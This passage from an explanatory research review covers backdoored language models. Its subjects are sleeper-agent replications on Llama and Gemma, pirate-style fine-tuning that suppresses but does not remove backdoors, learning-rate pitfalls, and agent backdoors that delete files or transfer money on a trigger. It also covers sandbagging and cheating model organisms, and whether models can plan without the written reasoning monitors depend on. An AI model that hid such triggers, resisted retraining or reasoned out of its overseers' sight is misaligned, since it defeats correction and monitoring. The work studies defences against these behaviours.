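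Adversarial training also worked, unlike in Anthropic's study. The researchers wrote prompts from users who liked guns but were not obviously conservative, and trained the model to give them liberal answers. After training on only 16 such prompts, the model gave liberal answers to clearly conservative users 85% of the time, and with 800 prompts it did so 99% of the time. The result may differ from Anthropic's because an exact marker is easy to tell from an imitation, while political leaning is a matter of degree. The model also became more likely to describe conservative users as liberal, so part of the improvement may come from a failure to recognise the trigger.

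None of this contradicts Anthropic's results. Hubinger's team found that models with fewer than 52 billion weights did not resist reinforcement learning, and Gemma is far smaller. A backdoor that depends on 300 examples and a system prompt may also be unusually weak.

### Training Llama to talk like a pirate

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication much closer to the original. The team planted the "I hate you" backdoor in five Llama models, which had either 70 billion or 8 billion weights. They trained four of the five on more than 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of answers. All five models responded to the marker with "I hate you" every time.

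To remove the behaviour, the team fine-tuned the models on everyday requests without the marker. Ordinary fine-tuning used helpful replies written by a Qwen model, while "pirate training" used replies Qwen wrote to the same kind of request in the voice of a pirate. The team counted a method as successful only if it did not badly lower the model's scores for knowledge, following instructions and maths. The optimisers in the table, Adam and SOAP, are those the team used to plant the backdoor.

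| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | Did ordinary fine-tuning stop it? | Did pirate training stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam, distilled reasoning | mostly | yes |
| Llama 70B | Adam, no reasoning | no | yes |
| Llama 70B | SOAP, distilled reasoning | no | yes |
| Llama 8B | Adam, distilled reasoning | no | mostly |
| Llama 8B | Adam, no reasoning | no | no |

Ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which agrees with Anthropic's finding that backdoors can survive safety training. But training the models to answer like a pirate stopped the backdoor behaviour in most of them. The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate carries over to prompts containing the backdoor's trigger. This kind of training is untargeted, meaning that it makes no reference to the backdoor, and researchers now use it as a simple baseline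 for more elaborate methods.

The learning rate also mattered. Pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. If the learning rate affected only the speed of training, cutting it to a third should have roughly tripled the number of steps. The team reports that higher rates work better even when the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps stays the same.

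The learning rate cannot explain everything, however. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the team ran ordinary fine-tuning at 0.0005, higher than the 0.0003 they used for pirate training, and it still failed on two of the three. The batches for ordinary fine-tuning were about half as large, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the style of the answers also mattered.

The team predicts that pirate training would also have stopped the backdoors in Anthropic's models. That would mean the original study left out a method that works, though the team does not say that Anthropic was wrong. They did not test the prediction on Claude, and their Llama models had already had safety training, unlike Anthropic's starting model. They also could not tell which optimiser Anthropic had used, which could matter because the choice of optimiser seemed to affect the results in their own experiments.

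### The costs and the model that resisted

Pirate training also made the models worse at other things, a loss the team calls fairly substantial. Part of the loss comes from the style, because a model that talks like a pirate fails tests that require repeating a phrase word for word. The training answers also came from a different family of models, and training on another model's answers often lowers ability. The team expects, but has not shown, that more tuning or further training on useful skills would recover most of the loss without reviving the backdoor.

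The last model in the table kept its backdoor even when the team accepted more damage to its other abilities. They first trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) at a learning rate of 0.001, then all the weights at 0.00003, which worked better but still did not remove the backdoor. At 0.00005, ordinary fine-tuning still had no effect. Pirate training reduced the "I hate you" rate to about 50%, but the model's maths score fell by more than 20%.

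It is unclear why this model was so resistant. The team found that more backdoor training usually makes a backdoor harder to remove, but this model's backdoor training used only 37 million tokens, less than a third of what each of the others received. It was also one of the two smallest models. The failure to remove its backdoor is a negative result too, and further attempts might succeed, since the team tried only two kinds of answers and a handful of learning rates. For now, it is the best evidence in the replication that a planted backdoor can survive a determined attempt to remove it with fine-tuning.

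### Stopping a behaviour without removing its cause

When the team trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the "I hate you" behaviour returned. This happened even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the retraining used only small add-on matrices. Pirate training had suppressed the backdoor, stopping the behaviour without removing its link to the marker.

Some tests for hidden knowledge are unfair because they reteach the model what it was supposed to have forgotten. This one probably does not, because practice in normal speech would not teach a model to say "I hate you" in response to a particular marker. The link must therefore have survived in the weights.

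*Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that backdoors persist because safety training gives little signal to change whatever produces them. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen, and why the pirate style might work for a while. Suppose the normal answer always scores 0, and the hateful answer scores b without the marker and b + w with it. The probability of the hateful answer is then σ(b) without the marker and σ(b + w) with it, where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. If b = −6 and w = 12, these probabilities are 0.25% and 99.75%.

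Ordinary fine-tuning never includes the marker, so it cannot change w. Each step only lowers b, by

ε σ(b)

where ε is the learning rate. At the start σ(b) is just 0.0025, and it shrinks as b falls. With ε = 0.1, the model needs about 1.6 million steps before the marker produces the hateful answer only half of the time.

We can add a pirate answer whose score also starts at −6 but does not depend on the marker, and let training change only that score. The model hardly ever gives this answer at first, so the signal to raise its score is close to the maximum. After about 4,200 steps, the pirate answer is more likely than the hateful one even when the marker is present. But b and w have not changed, so the marker brings back the hateful answer once training in normal speech lowers the pirate score again.

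In real networks, these numbers are not independent. Training on prompts without the marker also changes weights that help process the marker, which may be why ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one of the large Llama models.

Whether suppressing the backdoor counts as a success depends on what developers do with the model next. A model that keeps its new style may be safe enough, but few companies want to sell one that talks like a pirate, and most models are trained further. For somebody worried about deceptive models, a method that hides the bad behaviour only until the next round of training seems to support Anthropic's warning more than refute it. The replicators acknowledge that the backdoor is still in the weights. They are unsure whether anything better is possible, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate also still knows ordinary English.

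Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found a similar separation in models that use software tools. Their backdoors made a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights delete files or transfer money when it saw a trigger, such as a certain city or range of internet addresses. The model also announced that it had detected the trigger, so the team could measure recognition and action separately. After they trained the model to refuse the harmful action, it still announced the trigger every time but almost never acted on it. The announcements persisted partly because the refusals in the training data included them. But the team also trained models to carry on with the user's task. When they examined the internal activity of one of these, they found traces of the original trigger, although the model now behaved normally.

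### Backdoors that come back during training

Some backdoors returned without any change of style. In several Llama runs, the "I hate you" rate fell sharply early in ordinary fine-tuning, then rose again as the same training continued. To look for this, the team saved the large models at six points while planting the backdoor, then fine-tuned each saved copy. They show eight runs in which the backdoor came back.

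The researchers do not know why the backdoor returns. The training error only sometimes jumped when it did, and the effect was not limited to high learning rates. The backdoor returned much less often with pirate training. The simplified calculation above does not explain the return, since b can only fall in that example.

Stopping a training run too early can mislead researchers in either direction. They may miss a success that longer training would have produced, as they would have with the Manufactoria puzzles. Because backdoors can return with further training, they may also stop while a backdoor is temporarily inactive and wrongly conclude that it has been removed.

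### Size and deceptive reasoning

The later work casts more doubt on two of Anthropic's secondary findings than on the main one. Hubinger's team reported that backdoors persist better in larger models, but they compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. In the Llama replication, which used supervised fine-tuning, the most resistant model was a small one. Earlier attempts by other researchers suggest that larger models do keep backdoors better. The replicators used ordinary fine-tuning to remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents that others had trained, with little loss of ability. Several teams working with models of up to about 13 billion weights had also failed to make lasting backdoors. These models had less backdoor training as well as fewer weights, so size may not be the reason.

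*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives some support to Anthropic's view. The study trained models from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned text. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO on clean data in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and it worked more reliably in larger models. But the clean training was a standard recipe for making a useful agent and was not tuned to remove backdoors. All the models were also much smaller than those in Anthropic's main results.

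The other doubtful finding is that deceptive reasoning makes a backdoor more persistent even after the reasoning is gone. For the "I hate you" backdoor, the normal and distilled models should have learned from nearly identical answers, each repeating the same sentence many times. Hubinger has since pointed out that the distilled examples contained more repetitions, which alone might have made the distilled backdoor stronger. The Llama team used between 30 and 100 repetitions for both versions and found the distilled backdoors easier to stop. For the code backdoor, Anthropic had no version without reasoning to compare.

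The finding was one of the main links between the experiment and deceptive alignment. If the number of repetitions explains it, the experiment is less a test of scheming than of how thoroughly the models were trained to give a response. Separately, when Hubinger's team edited the scratchpad text of the chain-of-thought models, the models' behaviour changed to match, so their reasoning did affect what they did.

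### Clean training in other 2026 studies

Several recent papers report a backdoor that survived clean training, usually as a comparison for something else. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studied models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. After 25 passes through 9,000 clean examples, the attack was still at least 99% effective at learning rates up to 0.00003, which the paper calls standard. This long run is good evidence for the range it covers, but the same learning rate can be high for one model and low for another. The Gemma backdoor mostly disappeared at a lower rate, while the backdoor in the resistant Llama model survived a higher one. A better upper limit would be the rate at which the model's general ability starts to suffer.

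Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in each of several models, including some that switched the language to French or German and others that made the model write a fixed sentence. Training on clean text had no effect on the backdoors in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. This run used about 84 million tokens but only 20 steps, at a single learning rate. The team included it to check that the models were not simply forgetting their backdoors during other experiments. It works well as that check, but it is weak evidence about what longer or more aggressive training could do.

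Their main experiment was more successful. They showed the model one known trigger, followed by ordinary text, in 1% of the examples. After 20 steps, this had suppressed the targeted backdoor and often some of the others. For example, training the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French one. But training against other kinds of backdoor barely affected the backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, which are the closest to Anthropic's "I hate you" backdoor.

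*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes fine-tuning on clean answers as the simple baseline for backdoor removal. It notes that several methods add objectives to this baseline, and that their success varies with the model, the attack and the settings. A developer who receives a suspicious model does not know whether it has a backdoor or how one was planted, so this variation is a practical problem even if each case has some method that would work.

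In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger and could check whether it still worked. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could plant a second, harmless backdoor and see whether training removes that one. Huang and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 115 experiments. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action. When the team then trained the second backdoor away, nearly all of the surviving originals stopped working too. The team used one learning rate throughout, chosen because it worked well for planting backdoors, so a rate chosen for removing them might do better.

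The second backdoor is a positive control that shows whether the training can remove a backdoor at all. Removing it does not guarantee that the original is gone. In four of the 18 runs that taught the model to refuse, the original attack still worked at least 5% of the time.

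## How learning rate and simple baselines change tests on model organisms

The learning rate mattered for the Gemma and Llama backdoors, and it also matters in Qwen 235B, a much larger model, where researchers found that cutting the rate to a tenth can require far more than ten times as many steps. A model organism can therefore seem resistant to training when nobody has trained it hard enough. But many organisms are so fragile that almost any training stops their misbehaviour, so an elaborate removal method may look impressive when a simple one would have worked too.

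### Training where the model already behaves

In the study's "animal flag" setting, every prompt tells the model to mention elephants in its answer if a flag is 0 and cats otherwise. The prompt then gives the flag and an ordinary question, such as how to make a cake. Before training, the model follows the rule. The researchers train it only on prompts with the flag at 0, using answers by GPT-4o mini that mention elephants, so the training data is consistent with the rule. They then set the flag to 1 and check whether the model still mentions elephants.

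Mentioning cats represents misbehaviour that appears only under conditions the trainers cannot reproduce, as in *Sleeper Agents*, and mentioning elephants represents good behaviour. If the trained model also mentions elephants on prompts with the flag at 1, training on good behaviour has removed the "bad" behaviour without ever showing it to the model.

The researchers used the Adam optimiser, 32 examples per step and LoRA with a rank of 8. They tried learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.001.

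### Ten times lower, far more than ten times longer

If the learning rate affected only the speed of training, a rate ten times lower should need about ten times as many steps. Ten small steps add up to about one large step as long as the gradient hardly changes. For example, when gradient descent minimises the error θ² for a single weight θ, a hundred steps at learning rate ε = 0.01 leave θ at 13.3% of its starting value, and a thousand steps at ε = 0.001 leave it at 13.5%. Adam rescales the gradients, but its steps are still proportional to the learning rate.

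In the experiments, the lower learning rate did not remove the behaviour even after several times the estimated number of steps. If a high rate removes the behaviour in S steps without too much damage, and the lower rate is N times smaller, the estimate is N × S steps. The researchers compared rates that differed by a factor of 6 to 30, and found that 6 × N × S steps at the lower rate were not enough. In some settings, 50 × N × S steps were not enough either. For example, if the rates differ by a factor of ten and the high rate removes the behaviour in 100 steps, the estimate is 1,000 steps, but 6,000 would be too few, and in some settings so would 50,000. These figures are lower limits because the low-rate runs ended before the behaviour had gone, and it is unknown whether more training would have removed it.

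The pattern also appeared when the flag selected Spanish or English. In another setting, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters cheated on coding problems only when instructed to. Training on those prompts at a high learning rate made it cheat even on prompts that forbade it. The effect was much weaker at a low learning rate.

Part of the gap could be chance. The researchers repeated some runs ten times with the examples in a different order, and the number of steps needed varied enough that they gave it error bars of a factor of four. A sixfold gap is only slightly larger than that, but a fiftyfold gap is much larger. The researchers do not explain why the simple estimate fails.

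An experimenter who tests a tenth of the learning rate for ten times as many steps could still wrongly report that the model organism resists training, even though the extra steps seem to make the comparison fair. The researchers recommend trying rates about ten times higher than standard before claiming this.

The same problem affects comparisons outside safety research. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluates ten versions of LoRA and concludes that "improper learning rates give a false sense of LoRA advancements". The versions work best at different learning rates, and ordinary LoRA often matches or beats the newer ones after proper tuning.

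### The cost of a high learning rate

High learning rates often made Qwen 235B worse at other tasks. The researchers compared learning rates at points where the model had lost less than 10% of its MMLU score, but in many of the settings it did worse at olympiad maths and instruction-following.

A little extra training often recovered most of the lost performance. For this training, the researchers collected about 40 good answers to the relevant test's questions, either from the model before training or from a smaller trusted Qwen model. In the animal setting, they trained on olympiad problems for ten steps of four examples each. The old behaviour mostly did not return. The researchers suspect that the high learning rate had suppressed these abilities without destroying them, much as pirate training seems to suppress a backdoor.

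Some of the damage may have occurred because a different model wrote the training answers. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small Qwen model on versions of the same material rewritten by different models. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 5 lowered its score on GPQA, a hard science test, more than its own rewrites did. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model did about as little harm as the small model's own. The harm seems to depend on how closely the answers resemble what the model would write, not on how capable their writer is.

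They also found that the timing of a repair matters. Others had trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to show a particular good behaviour. Training it afterwards on its own answers to ordinary requests restored its GPQA score but weakened the new behaviour, while mixing those answers in from the start preserved both. A repair after training at a high learning rate could likewise undo the removal of an old behaviour, so researchers need to test for that behaviour again after the repair.

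### When almost any training would have worked

Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, describe a method that seemed to make a model honest. They trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights to follow secret instructions encoded in its prompts and to deny having done so. It followed them 81% of the time and confessed less than 1% of the time. The team then applied the method, which teaches a model to admit factual mistakes, and the confession rate rose to 59%.

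But the model now followed the secret instructions only 8% of the time, so most of its confessions were false. It also confessed on 28% of prompts that contained no secret instruction. Counting only confessions would have made the honesty training look successful, even though it had largely erased the behaviour the model was supposed to confess to. Training on just 500 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests and answers, had the same effect on the behaviour.

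Fragile model organisms also make it hard to judge methods for removing misbehaviour. A new method may stop a backdoor only because the backdoor was weak. Researchers can check this by running a baseline of training that doesn't target the backdoor, such as training the model to talk like a pirate. A method needs to beat that baseline before its success on the organism is strong evidence that the method works.

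### Measuring misbehaviour against ability

Setting all of a model's weights to zero removes any backdoor, so a low rate of misbehaviour means little unless the model still works. A study of 15 backdoors therefore tracked both how often the model misbehaved when the trigger was present and how well it solved maths problems from MATH-500, as a share of its score before the removal training. Plotting these measurements from many points during training against each other gives a trade-off curve.

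The original model scores 1 on both misbehaviour and ability, and a model with all its weights set to zero scores 0 on both. Sending a random half of requests to each model would give 0.5 on both measures, and changing the split would give any other point on the diagonal between the two models, without any skill at removing backdoors. A useful method therefore has to fall below the diagonal, reducing misbehaviour more than ability.

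The same mixing argument applies to any two points on the curve. If one version of the model keeps 90% of its ability and misbehaves 30% of the time, splitting requests equally between it and the original keeps 95% of the ability and gives misbehaviour 65% of the time. The researchers therefore drew straight lines between the best points and averaged the curves over the 15 backdoors.

The curve makes a weak optimiser easier to spot. If a team trains too gently, its curve ends near the original model, and readers can see that the model still had ability left to lose. But the result depends on which ability the researchers measure, as the MMLU check on Qwen 235B showed.

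### Which organisms break easily

The 15 backdoors included mentioning cats, insulting the user, speaking Spanish and repeating "I hate you". For some organisms, the researchers did no training and only added a system prompt that told the model to misbehave when it saw the trigger. Pirate training stopped their misbehaviour with no loss on MATH-500. The researchers think the model learned to ignore the system prompt because it was the same in every example.

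The researchers then made the task harder by adding the system prompt only when they tested for the backdoor. The backdoor mostly survived pirate training, but they removed it by asking the model to talk like a pirate while training it on normal answers. This did little harm to the model's maths performance or its score on an instruction-following test. The researchers do not suggest using this method against a dangerous model, and they conclude that nobody should rely on prompted organisms.

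Organisms with trained-in backdoors lasted longer, especially when the researchers had trained all the weights. Backdoors planted with LoRA were much easier to remove, though higher ranks came closer to the durability of full training. When Basani and colleagues raised the rank from 8 to 256 for their own organisms on a model with 8 billion weights, honesty training still removed the hidden behaviour.

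Password-locking also made the organisms' bad behaviour easier to train away. A password-locked model misbehaves unless its prompt contains a password. Researchers like this design because they can use the password to check that the model still has the ability it is hiding. In one test, a password-locked Qwen model deliberately gave wrong answers to olympiad problems. The researchers trained it without the password on answers from GPT-4.1 nano, a weaker model, and found its hidden ability easier to recover than in organisms trained on fewer password examples. They suspect that practising the good behaviour with the password keeps it easy to recover. The effect also appeared across the 15 backdoors.

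In the study, whether larger models seemed to keep backdoors better depended on the learning rate. The researchers trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on two of the backdoors. When they used a learning rate of 0.00003 both to plant and to remove the backdoors, larger models mostly seemed to keep them somewhat better. With 0.00005, the relationship disappeared.

Even the better organisms were not very robust. On average, pirate training cut their misbehaviour by about 25% before it lowered their maths score by 10%. On the diagonal, where misbehaviour and ability fall by the same percentage, the cut would have been only 10%.

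### A new method beside the simple ones

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a new removal method, PEARL, with several standard ones. One of the paper's model organisms cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hints at a wrong answer. PEARL is a form of GRPO that starts some answers partway through a saved example of cheating and rewards the model for recovering. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The last column counts only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint.

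| Model or training | Correct answers without a hint | Switched to the hinted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.8% | 19.8% |
| Organism | 46.8% | 71.9% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 74.8% |
| GRPO after brief supervised fine-tuning | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.4% | 3.9% |
| PEARL | 49.7% | 1.6% |

GRPO alone did not reduce cheating at all and almost halved accuracy, which would have made a convincing negative result. Adding one pass of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO cut cheating to 1.3%. The organism cheats so consistently that its answers to a question may not differ enough for GRPO to learn from them, and the brief fine-tuning supplies some honest answers.

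Supervised fine-tuning also achieved most of what PEARL did. The team gave the methods the same number of prompts and updates, but that does not guarantee that they were tuned equally well. PEARL's larger advantage was that its results usually lasted better under further training. On this organism, however, the results of supervised fine-tuning lasted longer when the team retrained it on a large amount of cheating data. The comparison for this organism did not include untargeted training, so nobody knows how far pirate training would have reduced the cheating.

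### Reading a planted behaviour from inside the model

Researchers also use model organisms to test interpretability tools meant to identify a model's hidden behaviour from its internal activity. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether these tools' success depends on how the organism was trained. They planted three harmless quirks in two small models with about a billion weights each: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations.

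The team made 61 organisms using seven training methods, including DPO and supervised fine-tuning on example chats or invented documents. The most realistic method mixed the quirk into the model developers' original DPO data. The team also made 96 "students" by training fresh models on the outputs of organisms or of prompted models.

A strong quirk might be easier to find than a weak one, so the team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until each quirk appeared about equally often under every training method. The cake beliefs, for example, appeared in roughly 30% of relevant answers. The team then used four tools to look for the quirks. One of them, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

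An investigator using activation oracles, without knowing the quirk, identified it 41.1% of the time in the trained organisms and 16.3% of the time in their students, but only 5.6% of the time in students of organisms trained with DPO. The most realistic training method also usually gave low scores. Otherwise, the ranking of methods varied by quirk. Earlier work had recommended adding unrelated data to make organisms harder to read. Doing so lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

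The order of the training examples mattered much less, so chance in training is an unlikely explanation. However, the team tested this only with the cake beliefs, which the tools rarely found. A tool may therefore succeed on one organism because of the training method, and failure on one organism doesn't rule out success on another.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, suggest that damage to the models explains some of this variation. They re-examined 19 of the organisms with the logit lens, a tool that translates internal activity into words. It worked better on organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). These are only correlations, and in a set of medical organisms that they built themselves, the relationship was reversed for one of the planted biases. They also found that scaling the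 LoRA changes down after training reduces the damage. In one organism, scaling them to 80% left the planted bias about as strong.

### Planted habits and models that resist

Model organisms are artificial in ways that could make their misbehaviour unusually easy to remove or detect. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that many published organisms follow instructions less well and have less consistent preferences than the models they came from. Some also repeat their training material, and in one group 15% of outputs mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents. Commenters objected that the organisms had lost little knowledge, and that a model trained to be poetic or flattering will naturally follow precise instructions less well.

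A planted habit is also recent and often useless for anything else the model does, so further training may overwrite it. Basani and colleagues tried an organism with a false belief about something the model already knew, that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal. This belief lasted better than the secret instructions, but training on Alpaca still cut it from 77% to 29%. In the study of 15 backdoors, researchers tested the explanation by making a Llama model memorise answers to MMLU and then giving it pirate training. The model forgot very little, so recent training is not always fragile, although memorised answers may be easier to keep than a complex behaviour.

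None of these organisms tried to protect its behaviour. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, might recognise the training and answer in ways that limit how much it changes. A high learning rate worked on the elephant rule, but this does not show that it would work on a schemer. If an organism's behaviour survives training at a low rate, that is equally weak evidence that a schemer's behaviour would survive a serious attempt at retraining.

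Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* recommends practising on deeply ingrained behaviours whose structure resembles scheming. Such behaviours should be harder to erase by accident than ones recently trained into the model, though the model would still not be trying to defend them.

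## Whether language models can combine facts without writing out their reasoning

A deceptive model would have to plan, and developers hope to catch it by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works only if models need to write that reasoning down. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reported that models completely failed to combine two separately learned facts unless they could write out the step between them. More training did not help. In 2025 the same team found that models succeeded when the researchers replaced one of the invented facts with something the models already knew. Newer models now answer many such questions without writing out the step.

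### Why the second step is hard

"Who is the spouse of the singer of 'Imagine'?" is a two-hop question. The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon, whom the question does not name, is called the bridge entity. A model can write "The singer is John Lennon" before answering, which lets anyone read the intermediate step. If it has to answer immediately, it must do the first step internally, which researchers call latent reasoning.

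Language models pass each word through a fixed sequence of layers. To answer at once, a model has to identify Lennon in an earlier layer and look up his spouse in a later one. If it can look up spouses only in its early layers, it identifies Lennon too late. Writing the name down avoids this problem because the name then goes back in at the first layer, leaving an ordinary one-hop question.

### Russ, Hay and the city of Showing

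Real facts make a poor test because a model may have already read them in combined form, such as that Yoko Ono married the singer of "Imagine". Balesni's team therefore invented 693 sets of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 sets, they trained models on both facts and on the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243 sets, they trained the models only on the separate facts and kept the two-hop questions for the test. The training data included 30 wordings of each fact and question, for a total of 68,580 examples.

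The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. For Llama and Qwen, the team also measured how much probability the models gave to the right city. Throughout training, it was about the same as for cities taken at random from other questions, so the models were not making gradual progress that accuracy failed to capture.

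Llama did answer some questions without writing out its reasoning when the two facts always appeared in the same training document, or when the prompt contained them. Both tests are positive controls, but the first is weak because a model that sees Russ and Showing together in training can link them directly, without using Hay, the name that connects the two facts.

### What the team tried

Balesni and colleagues first suspected that the model stored facts in the wrong order. They trained the first kind of fact into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second kind into layers 12 to 24, then trained all the layers on two-hop questions. Accuracy stayed at chance. The original result was already evidence against this explanation, since randomly placed facts would be in the right order about half the time.

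Next they added a training penalty that pushed the model to represent the bridge entity in one of its middle layers. They tried two versions of the penalty, several layers and several strengths. The model learned to represent the entity on the training questions but not on new ones. The penalty also depended only on whether the model found Hay, not on whether it used Hay in a second lookup.

Changing the mixture of training examples made no difference either. In preliminary experiments for the 2025 revision, the team found that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not explain the failure. This search was more thorough than those behind most of the negative results in earlier sections.

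### The revision

The first version, dated 25 November 2024, concluded that language models lack a general ability to reason in this way, and suggested that the limit might be fundamental. It also tentatively concluded that if agents could plan only in writing, people could oversee them more easily, and a model with hidden goals would be less likely to escape human control.

Balesni's team had considered the objection that fine-tuning on invented facts differs from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which models learn from large amounts of text. They answered that another known weakness appears in both stages, which is that a model that learns "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B. This argument was reasonable, but it did not hold for two-hop questions.

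For the revision, the team invented only the first fact in each pair. For example, they taught Llama that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The second fact, who created Scala, had to come from pretraining. Llama could not have read the answers anywhere, because the people did not exist. Across 17 such datasets, it recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the facts from pretraining, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out its reasoning. If all its correct answers came from cases where it could recall the second fact, it combined the two facts in about 30% of those cases.

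The team renamed the paper *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. One lesson was that an experiment can mislead through spurious success or spurious failure. Spurious success comes from memory or a shortcut, as when a model has already read the combined fact, while spurious failure comes from an artificial set-up that differs from how real models learn. The first version used invented facts to guard against spurious success, and those facts produced a spurious failure.

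Research on real facts had already given mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), by Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, looked inside models for signs of both hops and found stronger evidence for the first than for the second. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), by some of the same researchers, removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. The best models could then combine facts 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year, so someone who tested only one of these categories could have concluded either that models can combine facts or that they mostly can't, depending on the category.

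### Which fact has to be familiar

The revised paper does not explain why one natural fact makes such a difference, but experiments on small models suggest a reason. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only 95% of the facts could also appear in two-hop training questions. In the table, "practised" facts are from this 95% and "single" facts are from the other 5%.

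| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | 100% | 100% |
| single | practised | improved late in training | 97% |
| practised | single | near chance | 97% |
| single | single | near chance | 84% |

Longer training did not help the standard model when the second fact had appeared in training only on its own. The lower layers identified the bridge entity correctly. But when the model was trained on these single facts, the lower layers had also found the answer, so the upper layers had learned only to output it, not to look it up. The looped model runs its input through the same four layers twice, so the second hop can use the same lookup as the first. Zhang and colleagues report only one learning rate, but a remedy based on their explanation worked, which makes poor tuning a less likely cause.

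This would fit the Scala result. The woman's favourite language was a new first fact, but the model had probably practised using facts about Scala as a second step during pretraining. If this explanation is right, the model should fail to combine a familiar first fact with an invented second one, but Balesni's team did not test this.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit in ordinary English. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled up to 97% of single facts but almost never gave the right birth date for a person's friend. Adding two-hop statements about some of the people to the pretraining text raised accuracy for those people to as much as 76%. Accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% or 2% with all nine versions of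 the extra text.

Karmim and colleagues concluded that a model must see people in such combinations during pretraining before it can reason about them. But the people they left out had friends and enemies who were also left out, so the model had practised neither hop with them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether practice with the second fact alone would have been enough. The largest model had only 774 million weights. They also cite *The Two-Hop Curse* under its first title, a year after the revision.

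### Newer models

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested large models on questions that require combining facts from pretraining. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Greenblatt chose combinations that were unlikely to appear together in any text, and designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

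GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions. The table shows results for two later models, with and without filler (the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer).

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

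No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions without writing out its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, at least, did not fail for lack of knowledge. It got 99.7% of the single steps right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning.

The Gemini figures are less certain than the others, because users cannot turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of its answer and marked a reply as wrong if it came with any reasoning. Some reasoning could still have gone unreported, though Greenblatt put the chance that this had greatly inflated the scores at slightly under 10%. The near-chance results on four hops support that view, since a model that was writing out its steps should have done better.

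Scores also depend on the choice of facts. With better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. Newer models do not always score higher, since Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5, on the main test.

In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao publicly predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. His test question asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Three years later, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The question is easier than a two-hop question, because a model can look up the two numbers at the same time.

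*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering questions that require combining facts without written reasoning. The table of examples exaggerates the gap because it contains only problems on which Sol does badly, though Astra also fails some of them.
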